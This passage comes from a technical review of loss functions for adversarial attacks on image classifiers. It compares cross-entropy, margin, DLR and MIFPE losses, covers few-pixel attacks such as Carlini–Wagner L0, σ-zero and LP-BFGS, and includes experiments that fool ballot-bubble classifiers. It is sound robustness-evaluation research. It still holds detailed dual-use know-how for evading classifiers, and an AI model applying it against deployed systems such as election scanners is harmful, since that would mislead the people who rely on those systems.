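where Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat photograph with logits 5, 3 and 1, DLR is −2/4, or −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, whereas CE becomes zero in 32-bit arithmetic. DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the image is correctly classified and turns positive when the label changes. The margin loss also changes sign with the label, but its gradient grows or shrinks with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle still mask it.

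The denominator also changes the direction of the attack. In the cat example, the weights for raising DLR are +0.25 on dog, −0.125 on cat and −0.125 on ship. Raising DLR therefore lowers the ship logit, while raising CE increases it. Croce and Hein intended this bias because it favours images where the top two classes are close and the third is well behind. However, as Xie and colleagues point out, DLR ignores every class below third place.

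The targeted form replaces the numerator with Z_y − Z_t, where t is the target, and the denominator with Z_(1) − (Z_(3) + Z_(4))/2. It includes the fourth logit because the original denominator would equal the numerator if the target were in third place, and the loss would stay at −1.

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ perturbations. With APGD, average robust accuracy was 54.0% for CE, 49.5% for the margin loss and 48.5% for DLR. Across all the versions of projected gradient descent they tried, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better, so they recommend DLR as the more stable choice. The differences were small under L2 limits. CE did better in all nine of their tests on randomised defences, whose outputs vary from run to run. An attack on such a defence has to cause misclassification repeatedly,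 and continuing to lower the true class's probability after the first one makes the error more likely to recur.

### Zero gradients with two classes

DLR is undefined for a two-class network because there is no third logit. Dividing by the gap between the two logits instead would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero.

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, ran into this problem with classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is marked or blank. For their loss, they kept only DLR's numerator, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed and no κ. CE failed badly on several of their networks, even though none had a defence. On a ResNet-20 trained on clearly marked and blank bubbles, the CE gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 test images.

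In one of their worked examples, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a margin of 97.8, and the gradient was zero. A similar image with a margin of 36.6 had a nonzero gradient, but by Barron and colleagues' analysis, that gradient would have lost the part that acts on the true logit. PyTorch, the software they used, speeds up some calculations by keeping fewer digits. This can make zero gradients more common, but they also occurred in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

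They then ran APGD with both losses. The table shows the robust accuracy of the ResNet-20, where the limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel and 255/255 lets the attacker replace the whole image:

| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bubbles only | CE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Margin | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
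| With ambiguous marks added | CE | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks added | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CE results cannot reflect real robustness. In the third row, robust accuracy rises with the limit, even though a larger limit can only help an attacker. Also, no classifier can resist an attacker who may replace the image with any other.

This is unusually clear evidence that the gap has a numerical cause. With two classes, CE and the margin loss rank images identically, and their exact gradients have the same signs. APGD under an L∞ limit uses only those signs and comparisons between loss values, so in exact arithmetic the two attacks would make the same moves from the same starting point. Misalignment between CE and the margin therefore cannot explain the gap.

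However, the two losses agreed to within 0.2 points on two other ballot classifiers, a linear support vector machine and a transformer called CaiT. A follow-up, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), did find that CE fell short on a CaiT network at the largest L∞ limit, even after extensive tuning, and it too switched to the numerator of DLR.

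### Rescaling cross-entropy

DLR and the margin loss avoid the softmax by discarding most of the logits. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, keep them all and rescale them instead. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors"), is

MIFPE = CE(T · Z / Δ, y), where Δ = Z_(1) − Z_(2).

The attack recomputes Δ, the gap between the two largest logits, at every step but treats it as a constant when taking the gradient. With T = 1, the usual setting, the two largest logits are always exactly 1 apart when they enter the softmax. Dividing by Δ = 2 turns the cat's logits of 5, 3 and 1 into 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the result would be the same if the network's logits were all a thousand times larger.

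Yu and Xu compared the losses using 100 steps of projected gradient descent under L∞ limits. Some of the resulting robust accuracies, all on CIFAR-10 except the last, were:

| Defence | No attack | CE | Margin | DLR | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.3% | 79.1% | 40.1% | 45.1% | 40.1% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.1% | 61.4% | 55.4% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.2% | 53.9% | 54.1% | 53.2% |
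| Fast adversarial training | 83.3% | 45.8% | 45.8% | 46.9% | 43.6% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 62.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.8% | 29.6% |

Underflow clearly explains the first row. The gap between that network's top two logits is in the thousands, far above 744, where even 64-bit numbers underflow. MIFPE and the margin loss both remove the problem and perform about equally well.

Underflow does not explain the other rows, because the gap stays below 1 for hypersphere embedding and below 10 for TRADES. Yu and Xu attribute these rows to smaller rounding errors. When they fixed the gap at various values of T on the TRADES network, the attack worked best near T = 1, where they calculated that rounding error is lowest. But the pattern was similar in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, and higher precision barely changed the result of the ordinary CE attack. They conclude that higher precision does not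 solve the problem. These results are also evidence against their explanation, because 64-bit arithmetic makes rounding errors hundreds of millions of times smaller than 32-bit and should have removed most of the disadvantage.

Rescaling also changes how CE divides its upward push among the wrong classes, and this may matter more. In the cat example, ship's share rises from 12% under CE to 27% under MIFPE. The effect reverses near the decision boundary. If the logits are 3.1, 3 and 1, MIFPE multiplies them by ten and ship's share drops from 12% to almost nothing. MIFPE thus spreads the push over several classes early on and concentrates it on the rival when the label is about to change, much as the margin loss does. This would fit Yu and Xu's observation that, on images where CE failed and MIFPE succeeded, CE quickly brought the margin close to zero but never below it.

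### The 2025 analysis of relative error

Yu and Xu had chosen T = 1 by experiment. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, tried to derive the best value. Before an untargeted attack succeeds, the part of the gradient that matters most is the one that closes the gap between the top two logits. They bound its relative error by

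ε_max / [c(1 − p_(1)) · |∇(Z_(2) − Z_(1))|], with c = t/Δ,

where ε_max is the largest rounding error (2⁻²³ in 32-bit arithmetic), p_(1) is the top class's probability after rescaling, and t plays the role of T. The gradient in the denominator doesn't depend on t, so the bound is smallest when c(1 − p_(1)) is largest. If t is too large, 1 − p_(1) vanishes, and if t is too small, c does.

With two classes, the best value solves t = 1 + e^(−t), which gives 1.28 for any network and image. With more classes it depends on the logits, and for the cat photograph it is about 1.14. The fixed choice of 1 was therefore already close. The derivation simplifies by assuming that the absolute rounding error stays the same as the scale changes, but floating-point errors usually grow and shrink with the numbers involved.

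They also analyse three other phases. The same formula applies once a targeted attack has succeeded. After an untargeted attack succeeds, or before a targeted one does, the error bound keeps improving as t grows, so they raise t until just before the relevant probability underflows, and never let it fall below 1. Their loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes t at every step.

The experiments covered only untargeted attacks, and T-MIFPE improved on MIFPE by at most 0.19 points, lowering robust accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network from 47.24% to 47.05%. A larger ensemble of attacks lowered the same network's robust accuracy to 39.76%, so most of the remaining overestimate had some other cause. On both ImageNet networks, T-MIFPE was worse than MIFPE, by 0.02 and 0.08 points. These results suggest that rounding is not a major obstacle once the logits are on a sensible scale, since optimising the scale achieved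 so little.

### Speed against reach in targeted attacks

In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak and colleagues favoured CE for its speed after testing targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images against an undefended ResNet-50. They compared four ways of computing each step: the CE gradient, its sign, the gradient of the target's logit alone, and a two-logit version based on the Carlini–Wagner loss with κ = 20.

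They ran everything twice. In one experiment they multiplied each gradient by the same constant, and in the other they rescaled every step to the same total change. The average number of steps before the prediction changed was:

| Step computed from | Same multiplier | Same total change per step |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of CE | 80 | 116 |
| Target logit | 134 | 80 |
| Two logits | 126 | 95 |

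The sign of CE was fastest in the first experiment because it took much larger steps, which is why it fell to slowest in the second. The logit losses needed more steps than CE in both experiments, but each step took nearly the same computing time.

In this study, the gradient of the cross-entropy (CE) loss faded only after the attack had succeeded, which limited the classifier's confidence in the wrong class but not the attack's success rate. In the untargeted attacks on the ballot classifiers, the gradient vanished before the attack began.

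Later work weakens the case for choosing CE for its speed. At the start of a targeted attack on a confident network, CE and the targeted margin loss have almost the same gradient. The gap between 55 and 95 steps must therefore arise later in the attack or from the two-logit version, which adjusts its two weights to hold the target's lead at 20. In untargeted attacks on TRADES and one other defended network, Yu and Xu found that MIFPE converged faster than CE, the margin loss and DLR. This suggests an attack can use all the logits, as CE does, without CE's vanishing gradient.

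### What carries over to few-pixel attacks

Apart from the distillation experiments, these results come from attacks that are allowed to change every pixel. The softmax arithmetic also applies to few-pixel attacks, because the weights on the logits depend only on the network's output for the current image. If CE's gradient is zero at the original image, it is zero whether the attacker may change 20 pixels or all of them, so it can't be used to choose which pixels to change.

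A partial collapse can also make a few-pixel attack choose the wrong pixel. Suppose the true class is cat, and a small change to pixel A would raise the dog logit by 1 and lower the cat logit by 3, while the same change to pixel B would raise the dog logit by 2 and the cat logit by 1. Pixel A narrows the margin by 4 and pixel B by only 1. If the loss's derivative with respect to the cat logit has rounded to zero, the computed gradient reflects only the changes to the dog logit and ranks B above A. A dense sign attack would still move both pixels in the right direction, but a one-pixel attack would choose B.

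When an attack ranks pixels by the size of their gradients, any error that differs between pixels can change the ranking. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens on ordinary networks and how long the effect lasts. Turning one pixel from black to white may shift the logits enough to restore a usable gradient, which would end the effect.

Barron and colleagues rewrite cross-entropy so that the software never adds the small term to 1, which keeps the gradient with respect to the true logit accurate. In principle, this would fix the ranking for margins up to about 88, but it cannot help a network whose logits are thousands apart. They tested the method in training, not in attacks.

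The sizes of the improvements from DLR and MIFPE do not carry over to few-pixel attacks, because they depend on the networks, the L∞ limit and sign steps that move every feature equally. DLR has not helped under an L0 constraint. The best T could also differ, because a few well-chosen pixels may raise only one or two of the wrong classes, which would leave less to gain from spreading the gradient across all of them.

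## How the loss sets perturbation size and confidence

A penalty attack minimises ‖δ‖ + c·L, the size of the perturbation δ plus c times a loss L that falls as the attack gets closer to success. Until the label changes, the loss term pushes the perturbation to grow, while the size term pushes it to shrink. After the label changes, the margin loss with κ = 0 stays at zero, so the size term shrinks the perturbation back towards the decision boundary. An untargeted attack with CE uses L = −CE, which keeps falling as the true class loses probability, so the attack may go on changing pixels long after it has succeeded. The extra changes make the perturbation larger and usually make the classifier more confident in its wrong answer.

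### A one-pixel example

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog, and an attacker may brighten one black pixel by an amount δ, up to 1 (white). Let the margin be m = 2 − 5δ. The label changes from cat to dog at δ = 0.4, and the confidence in "dog" reaches 0.95 at δ = 1. The size penalty is δ², the squared L2 norm of the perturbation.

With the margin loss and κ = 0, the attack minimises δ² + c·max(2 − 5δ, 0). The slope of this function is 2δ − 5c before the boundary at δ = 0.4 and 2δ after it. If c is at least 0.16, the function falls until the boundary and rises after it, so the minimum is at δ = 0.4 however large c is. A positive κ moves the minimum to δ = (2 + κ)/5, provided c is large enough.

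With untargeted CE, the slope is 2δ − 5c(1 − p_y). The factor 1 − p_y is 0.12 for the original image, 0.5 at the boundary and 0.95 when the pixel is white, so the loss term in the slope grows as the attack proceeds. Targeted CE minimises −log p_dog and has the slope 2δ − 5c(1 − p_dog), so its loss term shrinks as p_dog rises.

The table shows the δ at which gradient descent settles when it starts from the original image and takes small steps. If the attack reaches the boundary, the confidence in "dog" is given in brackets.

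| c | Margin loss, κ = 0 | Margin loss, κ = 1 | Untargeted CE | Targeted CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 (fails) | 0.25 (fails) | 0.03 (fails) | 0.19 (fails) |
| 0.2 | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.62) | 0.09 (fails) | 0.31 (fails) |
| 0.3 | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.21 (fails) | 0.39 (fails) |
| 0.35 | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.74 (0.85) | 0.42 (0.52) |
| 0.5 | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.60 (0.73) | 1.00 (0.95) | 0.49 (0.61) |
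| 5 | 0.40 (0.50) | 0.60 (0.73) | 1.00 (0.95) | 0.91 (0.93) |

(At exactly 0.40 the two classes tie. A real attack keeps an image just past that point.)

Untargeted CE first reaches the boundary at c = 0.32, where it gives the same perturbation as the margin loss. But at c = 0.35 the perturbation is already nearly twice as large as necessary, and any c above 0.42 turns the pixel white.

A more confident classifier makes this worse. Doubling both logits gives m = 4 − 10δ without changing any label, and with the margin loss at κ = 0, the pixel change still settles at 0.40. With untargeted CE, however, no value of c now stops the pixel near the boundary. For c up to 0.42, the pixel changes by about 0.1 or less and the attack fails, while any larger c turns the pixel fully white.

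Targeted CE has no such jump, and its perturbation grows only slowly with c. If Carlini and Wagner tested targeted CE, this would help explain why it did only moderately worse than the margin loss.

### Choosing c and κ

In the one-pixel example, every sufficiently large c gives the same result under the margin loss, but on a real network c matters more. Carlini and Wagner ran their L2 attack with the margin loss on handwritten digits for values of c from 0.01 to 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and it always succeeded when c was above 1, though with larger perturbations. With many pixels to choose from, a large c makes the first steps follow whatever direction lowers the loss fastest. This can lead to a distant part of the boundary, and shrinking the perturbation from there may not lead to the nearest part. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works,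 which gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98% of cases.

As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, a slight further change to an image right at the boundary can restore the correct label if κ is 0. Even saving the image could have this effect, because the attack treats colour values as continuous while an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner round the values after the attack and, if rounding weakens the attack, adjust one pixel value at a time to restore it.

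A larger κ requires the network to misclassify the image by a wider margin. Carlini and Wagner used this to make adversarial images that also fool a second network. They trained two digit classifiers, each on half of the training data, and attacked one of them with values of κ from 0 to 40. The share of images that also fooled the second network rose roughly linearly until κ = 20, where it was close to 100%. When they trained the second network with defensive distillation, they needed κ = 40 to reach 100%.

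κ is measured in the logits of the attacked network, so the same value can mean different things on different networks. In the one-pixel example, κ = 3 requires a white pixel. After doubling the logits, it requires a change of only 0.7. A study that uses one κ for several networks is therefore not asking for the same confidence from each.

### A large lead does not guarantee high confidence

Untargeted CE lowers the probability of the true class but doesn't specify which wrong class should gain. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.001, for a CE of 6.9. The classifier's confidence in its prediction is 0.999 if one wrong class gets all the remaining probability, but only 0.111 if the nine wrong classes share it equally.

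In practice, one wrong class often pulls ahead because CE pushes each wrong logit up in proportion to its probability. If the logits are 3 for cat (the true class), 3.2 for dog and 1 for ship, the push on dog is about nine times the push on ship. This favours the wrong class with the highest logit, but the available pixels may still raise several wrong logits together. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee high confidence under untargeted CE, so confidence has to be measured.

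The untargeted margin loss has a similar gap. Reaching −κ means that the rival leads the true class by κ, but another wrong class may be level with the rival. With κ = 5 and two wrong classes tied, the confidence is just under 0.5. The targeted form does give a guarantee, because the target must lead every other class by κ. With K classes, its confidence is then at least

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ)).

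For κ = 5, this is 0.94 with ten classes but only 0.13 with 1,000.

### Paying for pixels instead of size

The δ² penalty increases with the size of the change. An L0 penalty is the same for any change to a pixel, whether δ is 0.01 or 1, so it doesn't limit the size of the change once the attack has changed a pixel. With an L0 penalty in the one-pixel example, the margin loss with κ = 0 would be the same for all values of δ from 0.4 to 1, and the algorithm's step size would determine the final value. With untargeted CE, the best value would always be white.

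The loss also affects how many pixels the attack changes. If the attack minimizes the number of changed pixels plus c·L, changing another pixel helps only if it lowers L by more than 1/c. With κ = 0, the margin loss stops falling once the label has changed, so changing more pixels doesn't help. Targeted CE can fall further, but only by −log p_t, which is about 0.01 once the target's confidence reaches 0.99. Untargeted CE has no lower bound, so a large c can justify changing more and more pixels.

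An attacker can't simply follow the gradient of this penalty, because the L0 norm stays constant until a pixel's change becomes exactly zero and then jumps. Carlini and Wagner get around this by using their L2 attack to find out which pixels they can do without. Their L0 attack works as follows:

1. Run the L2 attack with the margin loss, changing only the allowed pixels. At first, every pixel is allowed.
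2. Multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of the loss at that pixel, which estimates how much the change lowered the loss.
3. Restore the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and remove it from the allowed set.
4. Repeat, starting from the previous solution, until the L2 attack fails. The last success is the result.

In each round, c starts very low (at 10⁻⁴, for example) and doubles until the attack succeeds.

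The gradient matters in step 2 because a large change to a pixel can have little effect on the loss. A pixel that moved by 0.5 where the gradient is 0.1 contributed about 0.05, while one that moved by 0.1 where the gradient is 2 contributed about 0.2. When Carlini and Wagner ranked pixels by the size of the change alone, the final perturbations changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

Taken literally, though, the rule conflicts with their choice of κ = 0. Past the boundary, that loss has a gradient of zero, so every pixel's contribution would be zero. Ranking the pixels requires the margin without its cutoff, or another way to keep the gradient nonzero at the adversarial image.

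The attack reached its target class on every image tested. For random targets, it changed an average of 16 pixels on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 410 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the average ranged from 5.9 pixels for the easiest target to 24 for the hardest.

Individual pixel changes in this attack can be large even with κ = 0. As the allowed set shrinks, the remaining pixels must change more for the image to cross the decision boundary, and Carlini and Wagner describe the altered digits as visibly different from the originals. The cutoff only prevents changes larger than those needed to cross the boundary.

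### σ-zero

σ-zero, the minimum-norm attack by Cinà and colleagues, replaces the L0 norm with a smooth approximation that has a useful gradient:

Σ_i δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001,

where i runs over features. A change of 0.01 counts as 0.09 of a feature, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. The gradient is strongest for changes of about 0.02 and over a thousand times weaker at 0.5, so the penalty removes small changes and has little effect on large ones.

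The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of features d, plus the loss

max(m, 0) + 1[the label is still correct].

The second part adds 1 until the attack succeeds. Cinà and colleagues set its gradient to zero, so it doesn't influence the steps. It only ensures that the loss is zero exactly when the image is misclassified.

The attack has no constant c to tune, largely because of the margin loss's cutoff. Before the attack succeeds, the margin loss usually dominates the gradient, because the size term contributes at most about 0.007 per feature on a CIFAR-10 image. After it succeeds, the margin loss contributes nothing, leaving only the size term's tiny gradient. The attack rescales every gradient so that its largest entry is 1, so even this tiny gradient produces a full step. The attack therefore alternates between crossing the boundary and removing features.

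Untargeted CE would break this alternation if nothing else changed, because its gradient is larger after success than before and would usually outweigh the size term. An attacker could fix this by dropping the CE term whenever the image is misclassified. The rescaling would also compensate for CE's small gradient at the start, so the two losses would then differ mainly in the direction of their gradients.

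The smooth penalty leaves many tiny nonzero changes, so after each step σ-zero erases every change smaller than a threshold τ. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises slightly when the current image is misclassified, to erase more changes, and falls slightly when the label is correct, to allow more. These adjustments shrink along with the step size. The attack keeps the misclassified image with the fewest changed features.

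With 1,000 steps, σ-zero found smaller perturbations than the other minimum-norm attacks in the main comparison. On an undefended ImageNet network, it changed a median of 5 features. The next-best attack, which starts from an image that is already misclassified, changed a median of 7 and took about 200 times as long. On the CIFAR-10 network that was hardest to attack, the medians were 32 and 34.

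These comparisons change the whole algorithm, so they can't show how much the loss contributed. Cinà and colleagues did test σ-zero's components by removing them, with these results on one CIFAR-10 network:

| Version of σ-zero | Success within 50 features | Median features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 73.0% | 32 |
| Fixed threshold | 71.7% | 32 |
| No gradient rescaling | 39.8% | 65 |
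| Fixed threshold, no rescaling | 13.2% | 505 |
| No threshold at all | 13.0% | 3,070 |

Every version succeeded on all images when the number of changed features was unlimited. The threshold matters most, since without it the attack changed nearly all of the 3,072 features. Removing the rescaling also hurt the attack, which fits the explanation above that the size term is too weak to have an effect without it. But every version used the same loss, so the experiment gives no evidence that the margin loss beats CE in this attack, though the design clearly relies on a loss that switches off.

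### Penalty attacks from 2025

Three recent penalty methods use other losses. Kanzow and Weiß (2025), in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, apply a general optimisation method to several problems, including an untargeted attack on a handwritten-digit classifier. They add an L0 penalty to the loss

L = log p_y − Σ_{j≠y} log p_j.

They reason that training made the first term large and the other log-probabilities small, so an attack should reverse both. They call this a heuristic and say the two parts may need different weights.

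With two classes, this loss is the margin. With ten, its derivative is 1 + 8p_y for the true logit and −1 + 8p_j for each wrong logit, so the gradient is strong from the start even if the classifier is very confident. But once a wrong class has a probability above 1/8, its derivative turns positive, and the attack pushes that logit back down. The loss therefore favours images on which all the wrong classes are about equally likely, which discourages confident wrong answers. It can also keep the attack from succeeding, because an image on which one wrong class is close to overtaking the true class scores worse than one on which all nine wrong classes are unlikely.

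Kanzow and Weiß solve the problem repeatedly, raising the weight on the loss by about 11% each time, and stop at the first misclassification. Stopping there prevents the loss from evening out the wrong classes after the attack has succeeded, but the loss can still do this before the attack succeeds.

*A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) uses targeted CE. For an untargeted attack, the target at each step is the most probable wrong class, r. The loss is then −log p_r, which directly rewards confidence in one wrong class, unlike ordinary untargeted CE. Its gradient with respect to the logits shrinks as p_r approaches 1 but never reaches zero.

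The ATOS attack uses two penalties, a smoothed L0 norm and an approximation of the L∞ norm. The L∞ penalty shrinks the largest changes, which the smoothed L0 norm barely affects. The ATOS paper prefers this penalty to a fixed cap on the changes because it adapts to each image and needs no preset threshold. The paper reports a 100% success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, begin with a dense attack and then learn which of its changes to keep. They minimise the cross-entropy towards the wrong label plus a penalty λ for each feature kept, to pursue misclassification and sparsity together. They expect to discard most of the changes because the dense attack alters far more features than necessary.

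λ implies a rough limit on confidence. On CIFAR-10, λ is 0.01, which is also the value of targeted CE at a confidence of 0.99. Above that confidence, perturbing another feature adds more to the penalty than it can remove from the CE. On ImageNet, λ is 0.001, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.999. These limits are approximate because the attack optimises a smoothed version of the penalty.

In this method, the loss selects which features to change but does not set the final size of the changes. A last step rescales each change the attack keeps so that a feature with original value x moves by at most x or 1 − x, whichever is smaller. A feature at 0.5 can go to 0 or 1, but one at 0.1 can move by only 0.1. CE therefore can't drive the values to their limits here as it did in the one-pixel example.

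In one ImageNet example, changing four features made a second network, which the attack had not used, classify the image as "mink" with 97.9% confidence, compared with 98.6% for the original dense perturbation. Across CIFAR-10, the attack changed 44 features on average, compared with 52 for Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. But the two attacks differ in much more than their losses, so we can infer little about CE and the margin loss from this comparison.

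### Stopping at the first success

Many few-pixel attacks have no size penalty and stop as soon as the label changes, which removes much of the difference in confidence between the losses. Suppose the attacker in the one-pixel example brightens the pixel in fixed steps. Both losses move the pixel in the same direction, so only the step size affects the final confidence. With steps of 0.15, both attacks stop at 0.45 with a confidence of 0.56. With steps of 0.3, both stop at 0.6 with a confidence of 0.73.

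If the attacker keeps optimizing after the first success, CE drives the pixel to white and the confidence to 0.95. The margin loss with κ = 0 leaves the pixel where it was at the first success, because its gradient is now zero. With κ = 3 or no cutoff, the margin loss also drives the pixel to white. High confidence therefore comes from continuing to change the pixel after the label has changed, which both CE and the margin loss with a large κ do.

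Cinà and colleagues describe Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, as looking for high-confidence misclassifications within its budget. Its objective does favor high confidence, but the search stops at the first success, whatever the confidence is at that point. Cinà and colleagues also stop σ-zero at the first adversarial image within the budget when they compare it with fixed-budget attacks.

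With many pixels, attacks using two different losses may first succeed by changing different pixels, so confidence can still differ somewhat even if both attacks stop there. But the confidence and perturbation norms that Zhang and colleagues report for each loss with their few-pixel attack, LP-BFGS, also depend on the stopping rule and the value of κ.

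## A direct comparison on four networks

To isolate the effect of the loss in a few-pixel attack, a study needs to fix which features the attack may change and vary only the loss. Zhang and colleagues came close to this with their LP-BFGS (limited-pixel BFGS) attack, introduced in 2022. They revised the study in April 2023 to compare three losses on four networks, and published a journal version in 2024. They concluded that margin losses do better on CIFAR-10 and cross-entropy does better on ImageNet, but cross-entropy also won on one of the two CIFAR-10 networks. A control run with a different optimiser suggests that much of cross-entropy's lead comes from BFGS optimising the margin loss poorly.

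### How LP-BFGS works

The attack has four steps:

1. Score every feature with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each feature contributes to the network's output for the true label. It adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference image, such as a black one, to the real image. The attack keeps the k features with the highest scores.
2. Replace each chosen feature x with an unlimited variable w, where x = (tanh w + 1)/2. Whatever value w takes, x stays between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner used the same substitution.
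3. Use BFGS to find values of w that minimise ‖δ‖ + c·L, the L2 size of the perturbation plus c times the loss.
4. Return the image that BFGS reaches after up to 200 iterations.

BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno, is a quasi-Newton method. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, whereas BFGS also uses the gradients from earlier steps to estimate how the slope is changing. It stores this estimate in a k-by-k matrix and uses it to choose each direction. A line search then picks a step length that meets the Wolfe conditions, which require the step to lower the objective by enough and the slope to be less steep at the end of the step than at the start.

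The BFGS matrix would have 9.4 million entries for all 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image but has only 400 for 20 features, so limiting the number of features makes BFGS practical. Carlini and Wagner describe a much older attack by Szegedy and colleagues that also combined CE with BFGS, in a low-memory version, but could change every pixel.

Zhang and colleagues set c to 1,000 and κ to 0. The gradient of the size term has a constant magnitude of 1, so at c = 1,000 it can outweigh the loss only where the loss gradient has a magnitude below 0.001. Once the label has changed, the size term can therefore shrink the perturbation under the margin loss but has almost no effect under untargeted CE.

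### The results

The study used pre-trained versions of ResNet-20 and NIN on CIFAR-10, and VGG-19 and ResNet-34 on ImageNet. For each test, Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 images at random. In each cell below, the margin loss comes first and CE second:

| Network | k | Success (%) | Confidence | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 59.58 / 56.01 | 0.44 / 0.81 | 2.87 / 6.76 | 0.80 / 1.80 |
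| ResNet-20 | 100 | 97.98 / 96.72 | 0.44 / 0.95 | 8.66 / 33.15 | 1.13 / 3.94 |
| NIN | 20 | 51.36 / 52.10 | 0.36 / 0.54 | 3.56 / 8.12 | 0.98 / 2.09 |
| NIN | 100 | 90.05 / 97.45 | 0.36 / 0.81 | 8.88 / 38.33 | 1.17 / 4.48 |
| VGG-19 | 20 | 9.71 / 14.57 | 0.23 / 0.27 | 2.58 / 6.82 | 0.73 / 1.83 |
| VGG-19 | 100 | 40.20 / 47.98 | 0.23 / 0.33 | 12.81 / 30.94 | 1.68 / 3.81 |
| ResNet-34 | 20 | 14.58 / 15.06 | 0.24 / 0.32 | 3.50 / 7.63 | 0.97 / 1.99 |
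| ResNet-34 | 100 | 44.55 / 52.23 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 14.23 / 35.15 | 1.83 / 4.21 |

CE always gave the higher confidence, and its L1 norm was 2.2 to 4.3 times as large.

CE's confidence advantage grows sharply with the budget. On ResNet-34, confidence under CE rose from 0.32 with 20 features to 0.70 with 400 and 0.93 with 1,000, while under the margin loss it stayed between 0.24 and 0.27 throughout. With very few features, an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary can't get much further past it, whichever loss it uses.

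CE's larger changes alone don't explain its successes. Zhang and colleagues also ran the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step based on the sign of the gradient, on the same chosen features. With 100 features on ResNet-20, this changed the image more than CE did (an L1 norm of 50.95 against 33.15) but succeeded on only 48.88% of images. Pushing every feature as far as possible in its initial direction often misses the values the attack needs.

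Their other two baselines provide little evidence about the choice of loss. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack had to reach a random target class, which is a harder task. SparseFool controls the number of changes only indirectly. At its sparsest setting on ResNet-20, it altered an average of 460 features and succeeded on 9.67% of images.

Zhang and colleagues almost certainly ran the standard margin loss, although their printed formula compares the true class with the weakest wrong class, apparently by mistake. An attack using the printed formula would continue until the true class had the lowest logit, which on ImageNet means falling below 999 others, so it would rarely stop and would probably change the features about as much as CE does. But the perturbations are less than half as large as CE's. The average confidence is also below 0.5 on every network, as expected if the attack stops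 where two classes are nearly tied, and is close to that of the Carlini–Wagner baseline on the same network.

### The split is not between datasets

Zhang and colleagues also tested budgets of 40, 60 and 80 features. The table shows CE's success rate minus the margin loss's, in percentage points, so a positive number means CE succeeded more often. The last column is the standard error of the difference at 100 features, assuming the two runs are independent.

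| Network | k = 20 | k = 40 | k = 60 | k = 80 | k = 100 | Standard error at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | −3.6 | −3.3 | −3.2 | −2.0 | −1.3 | 0.8 |
| NIN | +0.7 | +4.1 | +3.1 | +3.3 | +7.4 | 1.2 |
| VGG-19 | +4.9 | +5.3 | +4.2 | +7.5 | +7.8 | 2.7 |
| ResNet-34 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +5.1 | +6.6 | +7.7 | 2.8 |

CE performed best at every budget on three of the four networks, including NIN, which classifies the same CIFAR-10 images as ResNet-20. CE was the weakest of the three losses only on ResNet-20, so that result doesn't support a general claim about CIFAR-10. The number of classes can't explain the difference between ResNet-20 and NIN, since both have ten.

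The same budget also covers a much larger share of a CIFAR-10 image than of an ImageNet image. A hundred features are 3.3% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.05% of a 256 × 256 ImageNet image. It may be fairer to compare the networks at budgets where roughly half of the attacks succeed, which are 20 features for the CIFAR-10 networks and 100 for the ImageNet networks. CE then trails by 3.6 points on ResNet-20 and leads by 0.7 on NIN, 7.8 on VGG-19 and 7.7 on ResNet-34. This looks more like a difference between datasets, but the two CIFAR-10 networks still differ, and each dataset has only two networks.

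Zhang and colleagues suggest that CE does better on ImageNet because it can amplify the difference between the true label and the others, making the optimisation easier. On its own, this doesn't explain why the same amplification didn't help on ResNet-20.

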